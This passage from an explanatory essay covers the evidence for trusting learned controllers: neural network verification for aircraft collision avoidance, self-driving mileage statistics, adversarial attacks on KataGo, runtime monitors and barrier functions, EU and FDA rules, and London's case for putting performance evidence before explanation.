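Reluplex avoids most of these cases by calculating limits on each unit's total. Suppose a unit computes $\max(0, a-b+3)$ and both inputs are between 0 and 1. Its total is always between 2 and 4, so the program can replace the unit with $a-b+3$. For units that the limits don't settle, the program starts with provisional values, repairs those that don't fit the unit's formula, and considers both cases only if a unit keeps needing repair. Often, after the program had considered both cases for about 10 percent of the units, the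 limits settled the rest.

| Property of the networks | Result |
|---|---|
| If the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a set limit (a low score is good here) | Proved for 41 networks, no answer in time for 4 |
| Under similar conditions, "clear of conflict" is never the worst advisory | Proved for 1 network, false for 35 |
| If the intruder is directly ahead and approaching, the advisory is never "clear of conflict" | Proved for all 42 networks tested |
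| If the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the advisory is "strong right" | Proved for the 1 network tested |
| If vertical separation is large, the network never advises a strong turn | No answer in time |
| If vertical separation is large and the last advisory was "weak left", the next is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | False for the 1 network tested |

The last result revealed an input on which the network and the table disagreed, and the researchers planned to retrain the network to correct this. The 35 networks that failed the second property tend to repeat the previous advisory. The researchers decided this was acceptable, so they considered the property at fault rather than the networks. People have to choose which properties to prove, and a proof cannot show whether they chose the right ones.

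Even a property that is true and sounds relevant may cover very few of the possible inputs. The proof about an intruder directly ahead applies only to distances between 1,500 and 1,800 feet, narrow ranges of angles, and speeds of at least 980 feet per second for the aircraft and 960 for the intruder. That is about one part in 40 million of the networks' input range by volume. At those speeds and distances, the two aircraft would meet in less than a second, so although the networks are proven not to advise "clear of conflict", no turn could help by then.

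Checking such statements is hard in the worst case, as it is for sufficient reasons, and later researchers have worked mainly on speed and scale. *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) still included the ACAS Xu problems, some of which had originally taken days or never finished. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) describes a method that bounds the probability that a property fails. This method is useful when a property is false only for rare inputs, but its result, like a fidelity figure, depends on how likely each input is.

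The network in the proof can also differ from the one on the aircraft. Proofs usually treat weights and activations as exact numbers, but computers round them, so the result can depend on the order of the calculation. In double-precision arithmetic, $(10^{16} + 1) - 10^{16}$ gives 0, but $(10^{16} - 10^{16}) + 1$ gives 1. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) used such errors to find inputs that contradicted a verifier's claims. Katz, Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that Reluplex uses rounded arithmetic and does not fully rule out such errors.

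### Checking a whole encounter

Avoiding a collision can take a series of advisories, so Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, checked complete encounters:

1. They rounded positions, speeds and headings to a grid.
2. They started from every situation in which the two aircraft are at the same altitude and less than 500 feet apart.
3. They worked backwards, one second at a time, through the situations and advisories that could have led there.
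4. If they reached a situation in which the intruder was still out of range, they replayed the encounter forwards on the original networks without rounding.

They assumed perfect sensors, immediate obedience to every advisory, and an intruder flying straight at constant speed. Even so, they usually found a near collision in less than a minute. In one case, a fast intruder approaches from behind while the aircraft is already moving out of its path, and the networks turn the aircraft back into danger.

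In another case, the advisory changes from a weak left turn to a strong right turn a few seconds before the near collision, just as the intruder passes directly behind the aircraft. At that point the angle in the network's input jumps from −180 to 180 degrees, although the situation has hardly changed. Bak and Tran think this jump is a likely cause. An engineer could act on that explanation without understanding the rest of the policy.

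For aircraft flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, they proved in about 32 minutes that the system with rounding is safe under the same assumptions. The proof does not cover the original networks without rounding.

Random simulations, run for comparison, produced about 17 near collisions per batch of 1.5 million encounters when the aircraft stayed at the same altitude, and about one in every 14 batches when their altitudes were converging. All of these involved aircraft flying slower than 453 feet per second, while the backward search found cases at 882 and 964. The networks were an early prototype, so these results are not evidence against approved equipment, but they show how a system can reduce the overall number of collisions and still cause some that would not otherwise have happened.

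### How many miles without a death

Nobody can list every situation a car might meet on public roads, so much of the evidence for self-driving cars comes from driving them. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, an American research organisation, calculated how much driving it would take to show that such cars are at least as safe as human drivers. Americans drive nearly 3 trillion miles a year, and 32,719 people died on the roads in 2013, or 1.09 per 100 million miles. If self-driving cars had the same death rate $p$ per mile, the chance of driving $n$ miles without a death would be $(1-p)^n$. For this to be no more than 5 percent,

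$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3.0}{1.09 \times 10^{-8}} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}.$$

Smith (2018) quoted the result to other safety engineers in *Autonomously Driven Car Kills Pedestrian*, days after the Uber crash in Tempe. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover the required distance. At the 2024 American rate of 1.20 deaths per 100 million miles, that distance falls to about 250 million miles.

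The 95 percent confidence here means that cars as dangerous as human drivers would have at most a 5 percent chance of such a clean record, not that the cars are 95 percent likely to be safe. Even cars with a death rate 20 percent below the human one would have only about a 9 percent chance of passing the test, because they would still cause 2.4 deaths on average in 275 million miles.

Current studies get results sooner by counting events that are more common than deaths, such as injuries. In 2013 there were 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, about 70 for every death. By the end of October 2023, Waymo's cars had driven 7.14 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles. They were in 0.6 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, compared with 2.80 for a human benchmark. That is about four crashes, when about 20 would be expected at the benchmark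 rate, and the difference is much too large to be chance. That mileage is far too small to compare deaths, because human drivers would cause only about 0.08 over the same distance.

For the comparison to be fair, the benchmark has to match the roads where the cars drive and account for crashes that people never report. Fewer injuries may not mean fewer deaths if the rare, severe crashes have different causes. Developers may also change the software long before it has driven 250 million miles, so the record would partly reflect an earlier policy.

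### When an opponent chooses the situations

A track record is also evidence only about situations like those in which the system earned it. KataGo, a Go program that plays better than any human, had an excellent record against ordinary opponents. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes a program trained solely to beat KataGo. That program won more than 97 percent of its games against KataGo running at superhuman strength, though it was not a strong Go player in general.

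In the best-known form of the attack, KataGo builds a ring of stones around one of the attacker's groups. The attacker then gradually surrounds the ring, and KataGo does not defend it until capture is unavoidable. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned to carry out the attack without a computer's help and beat several superhuman programs.

KataGo's developers added positions from such games to its training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that a retrained attacker still won 65 percent of its games against the December 2023 version, which used 4,096 search steps per move. The developers also added positions from newer attacks, but another attacker then won 56 percent of its games against the May 2024 version, even though that version used 65,536 steps. The defences made the attack harder but did not remove the weakness, which appears in positions that a human player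 can easily handle.

Before the attack, millions of ordinary games could have measured KataGo's strength very precisely without revealing this weakness. The danger is smaller on the road because most road users are not trying to cause a crash, but anyone who wants to exploit a deployed system can search for its failures in a similar way.

The attack also produced a short, usable description of one part of KataGo's behaviour, although nobody has one of its whole policy. Safety engineers can look for similar descriptions before deployment. In *adaptive stress testing*, which researchers first used on aircraft collision avoidance, a learning program searches simulations for the most likely ways a system could fail.

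### Limits that apply whatever the network does

Engineers can also restrict what a learned controller can do. In one common design, a monitor checks whether the system is about to leave a stated *envelope* of safe situations. If it is, a simple backup controller that engineers have already checked takes over.

Suppose a car travels at 20 metres per second, the backup needs half a second to react, and the brakes slow the car by 5 metres per second every second. The car covers 10 metres before braking starts and another 40 while braking, so the monitor must start the backup when an obstacle is still at least 50 metres away. While every obstacle is farther away than that, the learned controller can take any action without causing this kind of crash.

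A *control barrier function* makes the intervention more gradual. It is a number $h(x)$ that is zero at the edge of the envelope and positive inside it, and the monitor adjusts the learned controller's action as little as possible to ensure that

$$\dot h(x) \ge -\alpha h(x),$$

where $\dot h$ is the rate at which $h$ changes and $\alpha$ is a positive constant. For a robot that has to stay 10 metres from a wall, $h$ could be its distance from the wall minus 10. With $\alpha = 0.5$ per second, the robot could approach at 20 metres per second from 50 metres away, at 5 from 20 metres, and not at all at 10 metres. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes the use of such functions on a modified F-16 jet.

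The safety argument no longer depends on understanding the learned policy, but it does depend on accurate sensors and a correct model of the vehicle. On ice, for example, the car's brakes might slow it by only 1 metre per second each second, and it would need 210 metres to stop. The backup also has to act as soon as the monitor triggers it, whereas Uber's system delayed braking. Even a working backup can hide faults in the learned controller, as Motional's emergency brake did.

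For collision avoidance, the original table can serve as the backup. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, compared a neural network's advisories with every entry in the table and stored the entries the network got wrong. In flight, the system first checks these stored entries and uses the network only if the situation is not among them. In the best designs, the network was right on at least 97 percent of entries, and the combined system took up almost 1,000 times less space than the table for horizontal advisories.

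This again divides a description into an explanation and a list of corrections, but nobody has to read either part. The guarantee covers the table's grid points but not the situations between them, and Christensen and colleagues used simplified versions of the collision-avoidance system. The method also requires a complete table of correct answers, which nobody has for driving or medicine.

### What the rules require

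The evidence described so far can support approval without an explanation of the whole policy, and current rules mostly do not require one. According to Christensen and colleagues, under machine learning guidance published as a concept paper by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), developers should set measurable limits on how far performance may fall on new data, check the system against written requirements, and show that it behaves stably throughout its stated operating conditions, including rare cases. They should also provide understandable information about outputs where pilots or other users need it. Where developers cannot explain a model well enough, they can use other safeguards to reduce the remaining risk.

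Article 13 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret their output and use them properly. Developers must supply instructions that cover each system's accuracy, limitations and known risks. Article 14 requires human supervisors to be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, notice malfunctions, and override or stop it. It does not specify how supervisors should recognise a malfunction, which was the difficulty at Hoogovens.

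Article 86 of the EU AI Act applies when an organisation uses certain high-risk systems to make a decision that significantly affects someone. That person has a right to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. A refused loan applicant might still receive an explanation that leaves out their postcode, even if it influenced the decision.

An amendment that took effect in July 2026 delayed the duties for high-risk systems. Articles 13 and 14 now apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as lending and recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already need safety approval, such as many medical devices. Article 86 is in a different chapter and has a general starting date of 2 August 2026, but it depends on the rules that define high-risk systems, so people probably can't rely on it before December 2027. The Act largely leaves aircraft to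 aviation law, which must take the Act's requirements into account.

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews medical devices mainly for evidence that they are safe and effective for a stated use. Its January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices recommends that developers describe the model and its data, report performance for different patient groups, and plan how to monitor the device in use. Developers can also ask the FDA to approve certain future changes in advance, which partly addresses the problem that the evidence may describe an outdated version.

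Under American law, software that supports a doctor's decisions can avoid review as a medical device if, among other conditions, the doctor can independently review the basis for its recommendations. This exemption does not cover software that analyses medical images.

| Rule | What it requires an explanation of |
|---|---|
| EASA guidance | Particular outputs, where users need it; not the whole policy |
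| AI Act, Article 13 | Neither the policy nor each decision, but users must be able to interpret outputs |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Neither, but supervisors must understand capacities and limits |
| AI Act, Article 86 | One decision |
| FDA device review | Neither, in general |
| American exemption for decision support | The basis of each recommendation |

### Medicines that work for unknown reasons

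The philosopher Alex John London argues that medicine is right to put evidence of performance before explanation. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and lithium has stabilised patients' moods for half a century although its mechanism remains uncertain. Trials or long experience had shown that such treatments work.

Explanations, by contrast, have misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed removing more tissue would make breast cancer less likely to return, until trials showed they were wrong. Researchers also had reasons to expect high doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to protect people at risk of lung cancer. They stopped a trial early because the people taking the supplements had more cancer and more deaths.

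London wants regulators to limit each system to tasks for which tests have confirmed its accuracy, rather than let hospitals use any accurate system as they please. He also wants developers to look for the conditions in which a system fails, compare it with standard care in trials that measure patients' health, and keep checking it after deployment. He thinks the pneumonia-risk model shows the need for such limits, not for readable models.

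He also thinks a general preference for simpler models is dangerous, because patients may suffer if the simpler model is less accurate. Rudin would dispute that choosing a simpler model usually means accepting lower accuracy. In *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022) respond to the charge that favouring readable models is a "lethal prejudice". They argue that patients benefit only if doctors interpret and use a system's output well, so favouring an accurate but unreadable system could also lead to deaths.

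A more basic objection is that tests cover only the conditions that someone thought to include. If 3,000 patients use a system and none suffers a certain kind of harm, the mileage calculation gives 95 percent confidence that the harm affects fewer than about one patient in 1,000. That conclusion may no longer hold if the hospital buys a new scanner or starts treating different patients. The same problem applies to drugs, since patients in ordinary practice often differ from those in trials, but a software update can also change an AI system, while a drug's chemistry stays the same.

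London's restrictions would help only if someone noticed that conditions had changed. An explanation can sometimes reveal the danger in advance, as the asthma rule did, but readers can also miss it, as they did with the apartment prices. The objection is therefore a good reason to look for failures outside the test conditions, using readable models where available, as well as stress tests, runtime limits and continued monitoring. It does not show that a regulator should reject every system whose full strategy nobody can explain.
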